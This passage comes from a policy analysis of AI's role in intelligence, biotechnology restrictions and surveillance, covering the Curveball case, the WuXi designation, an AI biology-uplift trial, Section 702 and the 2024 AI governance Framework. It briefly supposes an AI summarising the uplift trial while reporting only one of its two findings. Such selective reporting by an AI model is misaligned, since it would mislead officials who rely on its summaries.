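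Several people had reasons to put t lower. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the mobile plants' supposed route. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. In April 2002 a foreign service wrote that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. A few months later, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned that the service would deny having said so.

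In December 2002 two CIA officers argued heatedly over whether to rely on Curveball. An aide's summary of the meeting played down the doubts and listed reasons to believe him. One reason, highlighted in an article hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, was that US contractors had replicated his design, with the comment "(it works)". The replica showed that the machine he described could be built, but not that Iraq had built one. The division chief says he later warned Tenet and his deputy. Neither remembers the warning, and Powell never heard about the doubts.

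### The same case with an AI system

Better software, even without AI, could have prevented the reuse of the fabricator's report. A database that linked each report to the assessments based on it would have attached the DIA's warning to all those assessments. A language model could also have found assessments that repeated a claim without citing its source. If asked to group the reports by source, it could have shown officials that nearly all the reporting on mobile plants came from one man.

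AI systems could also find contradictions quickly, but finding them was only part of the difficulty. Analysts already knew about the wall and had explained it away as deception. A language model asked why a wall might stand there could easily have suggested the same weak explanation, and would have made it sound better. The most damaging contradictions came from records that the CIA obtained only after the invasion, so no AI system could have found them beforehand. Those records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at the scene of a fatal accident in 1998.

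An AI system would probably have made some of the other failures worse. It would have found about 100 detailed reports from Curveball in the files, alongside a few cautious messages about him. The strongest warning was spoken over lunch, and officers softened the criticism when they wrote it down. Even a perfect summary of the files would therefore have understated the doubts. The system's technical knowledge might have added to the problem, because a model that knows a lot of biology can judge whether a design would work, and Curveball's story passed that test even though it was false.

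Powell and his staff spent several days removing doubtful claims from the speech. An AI system that compared their draft with the October estimate would have approved the passage on mobile plants, because the estimate contained the same error. To catch it, someone had to go back to the original reporting and ask who had met the source. Human reviewers can easily forget to do this too, but at least one CIA officer asked.

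### Restricting foreign companies

A government that wants to restrict a foreign biotechnology company needs to know who owns it, whom it works for and what it sells. Analysts get these facts from company filings, research papers and news reports, often in other languages. AI systems are good at this work, but a small misreading can have large consequences.

NSCEB recommended that Congress bar companies that work with US national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. It singled out WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, and called it biotechnology's equivalent of Huawei. In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026), the Act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology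 company of concern" and from contracting with a firm that uses such a company's products to do the contracted work.

A company can be added to the list of such companies if it is on the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon added WuXi to that list in June 2026 and published a one-sentence justification. The company sued, and on 7 August Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to enforce the designation while the case continued. According to his opinion in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon claimed in an internal report that a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund.

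National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* reports that 5.32% was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi, while the fund owned only about 0.001% of the company. WuXi was worth about $43 billion, according to NDTV's *US Court Bars Pentagon From Adding WuXi AppTec To China Military List*, so a 5.32% stake would have cost roughly $2.3 billion. The actual stake was worth around $430,000, which implies that the whole fund held only about $8 million. Comparing the size of the fund with the supposed stake would have revealed that something was wrong.

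The Pentagon also relied on studies that WuXi had supposedly conducted with universities under a Chinese defence agency and with a military hospital. The official study approvals listed WuXi only as a "Third-Party Laboratory", a separate category from the institutions doing the research.

Boasberg's account of how the Pentagon built its case does not mention AI. In BioCentury's *WuXi AppTec says 1260H listing based on ‘demonstrably false’ assertions* (2026), WuXi alleges that officials started with the conclusion and did "a handful of internet searches" to support it. The deputy defence secretary told Congress in October 2025 that WuXi belonged on the 1260H list, and the internal report is dated May 2026. This order of events is consistent with the allegation but does not prove it, since officials may have had earlier evidence.

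An AI system could make the same error by reading a fund's table of holdings and recording the percentage as an ownership stake. If the figure then went into a shared database, several agencies might appear to confirm it independently. A system could also catch the error with the arithmetic above, but only if someone had told it to check. If an official asked a language model for evidence of WuXi's military ties, the model would probably cite the 5.32% figure.

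Screening many companies at once can also produce more false alarms than correct flags, even when the error rate is low. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to screen 4,000 biotechnology companies, 40 of which have military ties. The system correctly flags 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 3,960, or 198 companies. Only about 15% of the 234 flagged companies then have military ties. Careful analysts could identify the false alarms, but an agency that summarized each company in a single sentence could restrict far more companies without military ties than with them.

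Courts can correct some of these mistakes. Boasberg noted that judges are "extremely deferential" to the government on national security, but still found that WuXi was likely to win. He could do so because the law allowed the company to sue and the government had to produce its records. The foreign laboratory in the invented case would have neither advantage. Even for WuXi, the ruling came after customers had cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors.

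By late November 2026, the restrictions were at very different stages, as the table shows. Its sources include *The Double Helix Bind* (Legal 500, 2026), *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) and *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China"* (Bergeson, 2026).

| Measure | What it would restrict | Status in late November 2026 |
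|---|---|---|
| Pentagon listing of WuXi | Pentagon contracts with the company | Removed on 10 November under the court's order; the Pentagon may list it again |
| BIOSECURE Act | Federal purchases from listed companies, and contractors' use of their products | In law; first list due by 18 December; bans may not begin until 2028 |
| Treasury's outbound investment rule | US investment in Chinese biotechnology, but not licensing deals | Proposed on 22 October |
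| Biotech Investment National Security Act | Licensing deals, which the government would screen | Introduced in the Senate on 6 August; pending |

WuXi could still appear on the BIOSECURE list. Boasberg described the Pentagon's listing as a necessary condition, but National Law Review describes a second way onto the list under the Act. The White House budget office can list a company it finds to be under a foreign adversary's control and a risk to national security, even if the Pentagon has not.

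Export controls apply to goods and know-how. In January 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain advanced instruments that analyse cells and proteins. Licensing officials have to judge whether the buyer will use the instrument as promised or pass it on, so an error in the buyer's ownership record could affect their decision.

States also make these decisions for reasons that have little to do with intelligence on weapons. When the Treasury included biotechnology in its proposed rule, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed this as a step towards making American medicines in America (*New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). A more accurate assessment of a Chinese company's military ties might not have changed his mind.

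### Paying for biotechnology at home

NSCEB's main recommendation was that the US government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. After consulting more than 1,800 people and reviewing classified material, the commission concluded that China was close to overtaking the United States. Just over a year earlier, it had judged that the United States was still ahead.

The commission wanted the Department of Homeland Security to protect biotechnology facilities and data as critical infrastructure, and the Department of Energy to create a single point of access to high-quality biological data. It also proposed a new office to analyse global competition, including future developments. The office would have to compare thousands of foreign papers, patents and companies, and would almost certainly want to use AI systems to do so. If those systems counted Chinese patents accurately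 but judged their quality poorly, the office could consistently overstate how far China had advanced.

Figures can change between sources even without AI. Legal 500 quotes the commission as saying that American firms would need "at least eight years" to find alternatives to WuXi. It also describes a trade association's survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies, in which 52% thought that moving the manufacture of marketed products could take two to eight years. If the commission took its figure from that survey, it turned the top of the range into a minimum. An official who read only "at least eight years" might support a much longer transition, or a much larger subsidy, than one who read "two to eight".

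The commission's assessment did not determine what the government spent. The Trump administration froze billions of dollars of biomedical research funding after the commission had finished its work, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*. An alarming assessment can leave budget choices largely unchanged, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

The government may also use AI in choosing which research to fund. In a later paper, the commission urged the government to streamline research funding and use AI in its processes, as Fierce Biotech reports in *US commission recommends federal research revamp to avoid losing global biotech edge*. The proposal does not show that AI systems already choose which projects receive money.

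### Rules for risky research and DNA orders

Some experiments that help scientists prepare for an epidemic could also cause one if something went wrong. Governments decide which of these experiments to fund, permit or ban. They also decide how carefully companies that make DNA to order must check their customers and the sequences requested. Officials need intelligence on who is trying to obtain dangerous material and how, and on whether foreign laboratories have had accidents.

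An AI system could influence the rules on DNA orders through the threat assessment. Suppose it summarises twenty reports of suspicious orders, most of which turn out to have come from students who filled in a form incorrectly. A summary that omitted this detail would make stricter checks seem well justified. AI can also help apply the rules by scoring each order and sending the worrying ones to a person for review. Whoever sets the threshold for review is effectively setting policy, even if that person is an engineer.

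Officials rarely learn whether they set such rules well. If the rules are too strict, nobody can point to a vaccine that researchers would otherwise have developed. If no attack occurs, it may be because the rules prevented one or because nobody was planning one. NSCEB recommended that Congress direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research, and favoured work on international safety standards, including with China where prudent. Neither recommendation settles how strict the checks should be.

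### Testing whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

Government decisions on biotechnology depend increasingly on whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Because AI companies usually know the most about their newest models, governments rely partly on a company's own tests when deciding how to regulate that company. If an analyst also uses the company's model to summarise the evidence, the model affects how the government sees the risks the company poses.

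In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. The company had not concluded that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but it could not rule this out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that summer how much several companies' models, including Opus 4, helped people who mostly fitted that description.

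Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

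Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that the models made success less likely.

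The trial does not contradict Anthropic's decision. The company asked whether it could rule out serious help, while the trial tested for any detectable help. So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success.

The study provides evidence that experts had expected too much. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would finish without models and 27% with them. Models that do well on written biology questions may therefore be less useful to a beginner in a laboratory than their scores suggest, because the beginner has to handle equipment and notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

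The results are less useful for judging the laboratory in the invented case, whose staff would already have the skills the participants lacked. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, and models have improved greatly since mid-2025.

An official could read in one accurate summary of the trial that language models made no significant difference to beginners, and in another that they probably raised success by about 40%. Both findings appear in the paper's abstract, but they could push the official in opposite directions. An AI system that consistently reported only one of them would be slanted.

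The trial was more independent of the AI industry than a company's own test, but the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, helped to pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder for anyone to choose a convenient result afterwards.

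Government testing could add knowledge that neither companies nor academics have. Officials with access to classified files may know which steps stopped past weapons programmes, and can test whether a model helps with those steps. They can also put the same questions to several companies' models, while each company usually chooses its own tests and decides what counts as passing. Government testers need companies to give them early access, preferably to a version without safeguards. If the testers keep their methods secret, outsiders will have to trust them much as they now trust the companies.

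The results of all these tests become dated. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. A regulator who waited for a trial of this quality before each decision would always be relying on evidence about models that were already being replaced.

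## Decisions on surveillance

An AI system's assessment of a foreign laboratory informs a decision about that laboratory. When analysts use AI to search intercepted messages, the results can also inform decisions about surveillance itself, such as whether to keep collecting the messages or give the system more data. Officials then decide whether to keep or expand the system using evidence that the system supplied. The agency can list what the system found, but not what a less intrusive method would have found.

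### Cheaper reading and fuller pictures of people

Sheer volume used to protect a good deal of private information, because agencies could not afford to go through it. In simple terms, data are worth collecting if:

share of items that are useful × value of a useful item > cost of examining each item

For example, if one message in 100,000 is useful, and a useful message is worth $5,000 to the agency, the average message is worth 5 cents. An analyst who costs $60 an hour and reads one message a minute costs $1 a message, 20 times what the average message is worth. If software can read a message for a tenth of a cent, the agency gains 50 times what it spends. At that price, the agency could justify collecting messages even if only one in 5 million were useful.

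In this example, the case for collection has become much stronger even though the threat and the law are unchanged. The calculation leaves out the time analysts spend on false leads and the loss of privacy, which does not appear in an agency's budget. According to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, more than two dozen civil liberties groups warned congressional leaders in November 2026 that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data. The groups were campaigning for limits, but an agency that wanted more data could cite the same fall in cost.

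Cheap analysis also lets an agency combine data sets that reveal little on their own. Imagine that a company sells the movements of a million phones in one city, without their owners' names. An analyst who wants to find one woman's phone can look up her address in a property register and her office on her employer's website. Perhaps one phone in 10,000 spends most nights near that address, and one in 500 spends most working days near that office. If the two facts are unrelated, the expected number of other phones that match both is:

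1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/500 = 0.2

The phone that matches is therefore probably hers. The analyst can see when she visits a cancer clinic, a mosque or a journalist, even though the agency may have obtained all three sources lawfully. An AI system could do to everyone in the data set what a patient investigator could always have done to one person.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes him alongside a court declaration in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that AI could use millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population in real time. Both men were defending their company's position and described what AI makes possible rather than what an agency had done.

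### How false alarms can look like a threat

An agency with data on a whole population can use an AI system to flag people who resemble known spies or terrorists. In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 500 are real targets. A system that flags 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would produce 450 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones, so about one flag in 112 would be correct.

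The agency might then tell ministers that it has identified more than 50,000 possible threats. The number would be accurate as a count of flags, but it would reveal almost nothing about how many targets the country has:

| Situation | Real targets | Correct flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 450 | about 50,450 |
| No real targets | 0 | 0 | about 50,000 |
| Twice as many real targets | 1,000 | 900 | about 50,900 |
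| Twice the false-alarm rate | 500 | 450 | about 100,450 |

Doubling the number of real targets raises the number of flags by less than 1%. A small change in the system's settings can double the number of flags, and so could buying data on another 50 million people. An official tracking flags over time might therefore conclude that the threat is rising when an engineer has only lowered a threshold.

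Checking the flags would not necessarily correct that impression. If the agency had time to investigate 5,000 of them, chosen at random, it would expect to find about 45 real targets. That would be a real success, and the agency could point out that 45,000 flags remained. The official might well approve more staff and data. Her decision could be reasonable, since the backlog would still contain about 400 real targets, but she would need to know that the rest of it was about 45,000 innocent people.

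### Feedback loops

What an agency finds also affects where it looks next, so a chance finding early on can set a lasting pattern. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how this can happen when software uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols. The patrols add new crimes to the records, but only from the places they visit.

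In the simplest version of their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. The mix of balls is the system's estimate of how crime is divided between the areas, and it also sets the officer's chances of being sent to each area the next day.

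If crime is equally common in both areas, she should end up dividing her time evenly. But in the model, her long-run division of time is random, and depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely, so she has a 50% chance of ending up spending more than three-quarters of her time in one area.

If she finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, she will eventually go only to B, although B has just 52% of the crime. But if the areas start with equal records, the records for A would typically have to grow more than 3 billion times over before B received 90% of the visits. For areas this similar, early luck matters much more in practice than the eventual outcome. Larger differences take effect faster. In simulations with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, the model sent every patrol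 to an area that should have received 56.7% of them.

Crimes that residents report make the problem smaller, because those records do not depend on where the officer went. They do not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues correct the model by discarding more of the records from the area the officer visits more often. After finding a crime, she draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is the other colour. The table shows the average result over 100 days if she spends 90% of her time in A and both areas have a 10% crime rate.

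| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 90 | 10 |
| Crimes found | 9 | 1 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes added to the data | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correction also works when the crime rates differ. If *p* is the share of visits that go to A, then A gains balls at a rate of *p* × (A's crime rate) × (1 − *p*), and B gains them at a rate of (1 − *p*) × (B's crime rate) × *p*. Both rates contain the factor *p* × (1 − *p*), so the areas gain balls in proportion to their true crime rates. The correction also brought the predictions of a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing system, close to the true rates, although they remained noisy.

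This assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are often skewed, and that their correction might then fail. For example, if officers search people more aggressively in A, the corrected system will still overestimate crime there.

An intelligence agency could create a feedback loop in its own surveillance. If software directs a satellite to photograph a foreign laboratory because earlier pictures showed lorries there, the agency will find more lorries at that laboratory and miss any at a laboratory it has stopped photographing. The same could happen if the software that selects intercepted messages for analysts learns from the ones they mark as useful, because analysts can mark only the messages they are shown.

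The loop may be weaker in intelligence because officials set many of an agency's priorities, and human sources and allied services report on places the software does not flag, much as residents report crimes to the police. But the correction would be harder to apply. The officer in the model knows how often she visits each area and whether she found a crime, while an agency may not learn for years whether the lorries mattered. Foreign governments can also move their work to places the satellites do not watch. Dividing attention in proportion to past findings may also be the wrong goal, since one hidden weapons site can matter more than a hundred smuggling routes. No public study has measured such a loop inside an intelligence agency.

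### Fewer people reading private messages

AI systems can also make surveillance less intrusive. In a hypothetical case, an agency holds a million intercepted messages, of which 100 matter. Analysts who search by keyword open 20,000 messages and find 60 of the 100. With a good AI sorter, they open 2,000 and find 90. They find more of the relevant messages while opening 18,000 fewer private ones, many of them probably about family or money.

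The false-alarm problem also shrinks when an agency searches a smaller group. If it applied the system from the flagging example only to 5,000 people in contact with known targets, and 50 of them were real targets, it would get 45 correct flags and about five wrong ones. Nine out of ten flags would be correct, compared with one in 112 in a search of the whole population.

Supporters of machine sorting can reasonably argue that software does less harm by scanning and discarding a message than a stranger does by reading it. Critics can reply that the agency still has the message and can later change what the software looks for. The agency may also spend its savings on collecting more messages. If it gave the sorter ten times as many, analysts would again open 20,000, and the software would scan 10 million. Sorting therefore protects privacy most reliably when something other than cost limits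 how much the agency collects.

### The debate over Section 702

The United States debated such limits throughout 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant for each person. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the agencies collect messages from nearly 350,000 targets a year. They must choose each target individually, so the programme is more like searching the 5,000 people than searching the 50 million. But the agencies also collect the messages Americans send to a target, and officers can search the collection for a particular American.

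Reformers want officers to get a court's approval before making such searches. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January that it would be a mistake to require another warrant for information the government had already collected for intelligence purposes.

Most of the public evidence that Section 702 is useful comes from the agencies that use it. In a fact sheet from March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave these figures for 2025:

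- 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information that the NSA had reported.
- 24% of all NSA reports contained such information.
- 90% of the operations against synthetic drugs that the CIA made possible relied on it "in some way".

These figures measure how often the information appeared, not what difference it made. If each article in the brief used four randomly chosen NSA reports, 67% of the articles would contain some Section 702 information (1 − 0.76⁴), even if it was no more valuable than anything else the NSA reported. Analysts do not choose their sources at random, and some of the information may have been irreplaceable. To find out how much it mattered, someone would have to remove it from a sample of articles and check whether the judgements changed.

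The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) also includes the 63% figure, which came from the agencies. The board exists to give independent advice on such programmes, but President Trump had fired its three Democratic members (Mother Jones, *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026), and its staff published the report in April without a vote by a quorum of members. The staff concluded that the country is safer with Section 702, partly because they had learned that searches for Americans' messages had helped to prevent threats to human life. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, then cited the report as a strong case for renewal.

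No public evidence shows that an AI system calculated these figures or chose the examples. Since the NSA uses AI to translate and triage intercepts, some of the Section 702 information in the president's brief had probably passed through an AI system, but the figures do not separate it from the rest. In the Just Security article, the former officials urged Congress to ask whether the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme each year, had received a full description of the AI systems used in it.

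### Searches that nobody counted

Much of the debate concerned how often the FBI searches for Americans. The oversight board's staff found that these searches fell by 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and attributed much of the drop to reforms that Congress passed in 2024. The number had been even lower in 2024, so The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the 2025 figure as an increase after years of decline.

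Other figures are also open to interpretation. According to The Record, only 28% of the FBI's searches in 2025 returned any Section 702 information. That could mean that most searches were unnecessary or that most exposed nobody's messages. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The board's staff also worried that some FBI officers were avoiding justified searches because of the paperwork and fear of punishment for a mistake.

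Goitein (2026), who favours reform, told Congress that the government made more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024, and that the real number could be much higher because the FBI did not track them all. In a secret ruling on 17 March 2026, the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which relies on reports by Wired and the New York Times, the court held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person.

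Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that this allowed agencies to leave filtered searches out of both their audits and their annual totals. If so, the omission would also affect the FBI's compliance rate, which the board's staff put at 98.5% for part of 2024. For example, if 9,850 of 10,000 logged searches followed the rules, the rate would be 98.5%. If officers had also made 2,000 filtered searches without approval, the true rate would be about 82%. Nobody outside the government knows how many filtered searches there were. The board's staff mentioned privacy risks from a filter that the FBI had used.

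The published accounts do not describe the filters as AI, but language models could raise the same problem on a larger scale. An analyst might ask a model what a foreign businessman's contacts think of a new sanctions law, and the model might quote an American's emails even though the analyst never typed the American's name. *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* (Restore the Fourth, 2026) argues that AI tools could bypass the question of a warrant for each search. The court's reported reasoning offers some protection, because it depends on what a tool does with an American's messages and not on whether the agency calls that a search.

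### How the renewal stalled

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. Congress passed two short extensions that month, and on 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans, but it would not have required a warrant. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day.

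Several of the obstacles to renewal had little to do with how useful the programme was. House Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency to the renewal. Democrats refused to support the June extension because Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting director of national intelligence. Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

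The lapse has not stopped collection, because the court's March ruling authorised it until 17 March 2027. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the agencies had not seen a substantial fall in the communications they collected, but warned that companies might stop cooperating. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that month that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met. Reformers preferred to wait for a Congress more likely to require warrants.

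### Data that agencies buy

Even if Congress required a warrant for those searches, agencies could still buy information about Americans from commercial data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI had violated the Constitution by obtaining months of a person's phone-location records without a warrant. The DIA does not think the ruling applies to data it buys, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Mother Jones reports that the FBI also buys phone-location data from brokers.

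The DIA told Congress in January 2021 that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of its location data. That small number does not show whether the searches were useful. Under this system, a person asks permission to look up particular phones. An agency that let an AI system monitor the whole data set for unusual movements might never need to request an individual search, even though the system would be examining every phone in the data.

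*Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, by the privacy group EPIC, cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon had asked the AI company Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic's contractual limit on mass domestic surveillance was an obstacle. The request may be compatible with the Pentagon's denial of any interest in mass surveillance, since the government could consider analyzing purchased data lawful and not count it as mass surveillance.

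OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which Just Security quotes, prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. This addresses purchased data more directly than a general promise to obey the law. But another clause bars only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information, and the quoted text does not define that word. NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow existing privacy law, but this would not stop them from buying data where that law permits it.

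### Britain's rules on bulk data sets

British intelligence agencies cited their wish to use AI as a reason to give them easier access to data. They hold "bulk personal datasets", in which most of the people are of no interest to them. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they needed a warrant from a minister, approved by an independent judicial commissioner, to keep and examine such data. The agencies argued that these rules were too burdensome for ordinary public information and made it harder to train AI models.

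David Anderson, a senior lawyer who reviewed the Act for the government in 2023, broadly agreed. Parliament then passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a judicial commissioner has approved a category of such data, an agency can itself authorise the use of a data set in that category.

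The evidence of need came largely from the agencies, as it did in the United States, but Anderson could question them before he made his recommendations. There is no public evidence that an AI system helped make the case. The new test depends on how much privacy people can expect in a given data set, so a property register and a collection of news photographs might each pass easily. But an agency that ran face recognition on the photographs and matched the names to the register could learn where the people at a demonstration live.

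## Laws and policies that limit AI's role in intelligence

Britain's rules on bulk data govern who may hold a property register and for what purpose, but not how an analyst or her software uses it to reach a judgement. In the United States, the main rules on that step are the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The standards are based on a 2004 law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons.

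### Standards that apply whoever drafts

The 2004 law makes the director responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. The directive adds nine standards for analysis. Four require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies, explain how uncertain their judgements are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The other five cover relevance, clear argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and graphics.

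These standards attach to the product, so an assessment has to meet them whether a person or a language model wrote the first draft. The 2015 text also fixes what words of probability mean:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

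In the invented laboratory case, the AI system's advice raised the analyst's estimate of the probability that the laboratory makes weapons from 40% to 60%. Under the directive, her assessment would change from "unlikely" to "likely". If the advice had instead raised her estimate from 57% to 78%, her assessment would have stayed "likely".

The directive predates today's language models and has no rule specific to them. A strict editor could treat the software that sorted the reports as part of the methodology and ask the analyst to describe its quality, while another could treat it as an office tool like a search engine and ask for nothing. The requirement to use all available sources is even harder to enforce, because an analyst who read the 15 reports on her screen would believe she had met it.

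If one of the CIA's planned AI co-workers both drafts a judgement and checks it against these standards, it may well miss the same alternative explanation twice.

### The 2024 Framework

The Biden administration added AI-specific rules in October 2024. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, covered AI in government computer systems used for intelligence, military and other classified work. It prohibited nine kinds of use, including producing and disseminating intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warning readers that it was.

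Seven further kinds of use were "high-impact", so an agency could go ahead only if it took certain precautions. Three of them bear directly on intelligence:

- using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence;
- classifying a person as a terrorist or other national security threat, where this could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- designing, testing or managing sensitive biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon.

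Under the Framework, an agency could let a language model write and send a finished assessment without human involvement if it warned the reader and took the required precautions first. Officials could waive the precautions but not the warning.

The rule required a warning only for products that rested "solely" on AI output. If a model drafted an assessment of the laboratory and an analyst changed "probably" to "likely" before approving it, the agency could argue that the assessment no longer met that condition, and the official would receive no warning. An assessment that an analyst wrote herself from material that software had sorted would fall even further outside the rule.

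The Framework also had a broader definition that might have caught some of these cases, which treated AI as high-impact if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. For the listed activities, it was enough that AI "significantly influences the outcomes", which is close to influence in the sense used here. The precautions therefore applied to an AI system that significantly influenced whether an agency labelled someone a terrorist. If the system instead significantly influenced a judgement about a foreign laboratory, they applied only if the agency decided that its output was a principal basis for the official's action, and few agencies would willingly decide that about a system that sorts information.

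The biological category would not have helped either, because it covered an American defence laboratory that used AI to handle dangerous biological agents but not analysts who used AI to assess agents held by others.

### The precautions

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write a risk assessment. This was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which is close to estimating what analysts would achieve without it. The agency also had to document where the data came from and obtain a sufficient description of any training data the supplier would not share.

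The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions. In the invented country of 50 million people, such a test of the system that flagged suspected terrorists and spies should have shown that only about one flag in 112 was correct. Under the Framework, an agency should not use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

Some of the precautions were looser than they appear. Agencies had to get an evaluation from someone outside the development team only "to the extent practicable", and the reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer. Agencies also had to look for harmful bias, including differences in performance between demographic groups. The sorter that missed half the vaccine reports on the laboratory could pass a demographic check, because such a check compares results across groups of people rather than report topics.

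The 2024 Framework required agencies to develop processes, including training, to counter automation bias, or over-reliance on automated systems. It also required them to train operators in how each system was likely to fail. It did not specify what the processes against automation bias should be or how agencies should tell whether they worked.

A chief AI officer could waive a precaution for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that the precaution would increase certain risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretary of defence had to publish the number of waivers every year. Agencies also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory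 of high-impact AI uses.

Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to adopt the precautions, which then applied for a little over 13 months before President Trump rescinded the Framework. The warning rule was still in force when the CIA's deputy director announced the agency's first AI-generated report in April 2026. If the CIA sent that report to readers while the rule applied, and no person contributed to the analysis, they should have seen a warning. Published accounts of the announcement do not mention one.

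### NSPM-11

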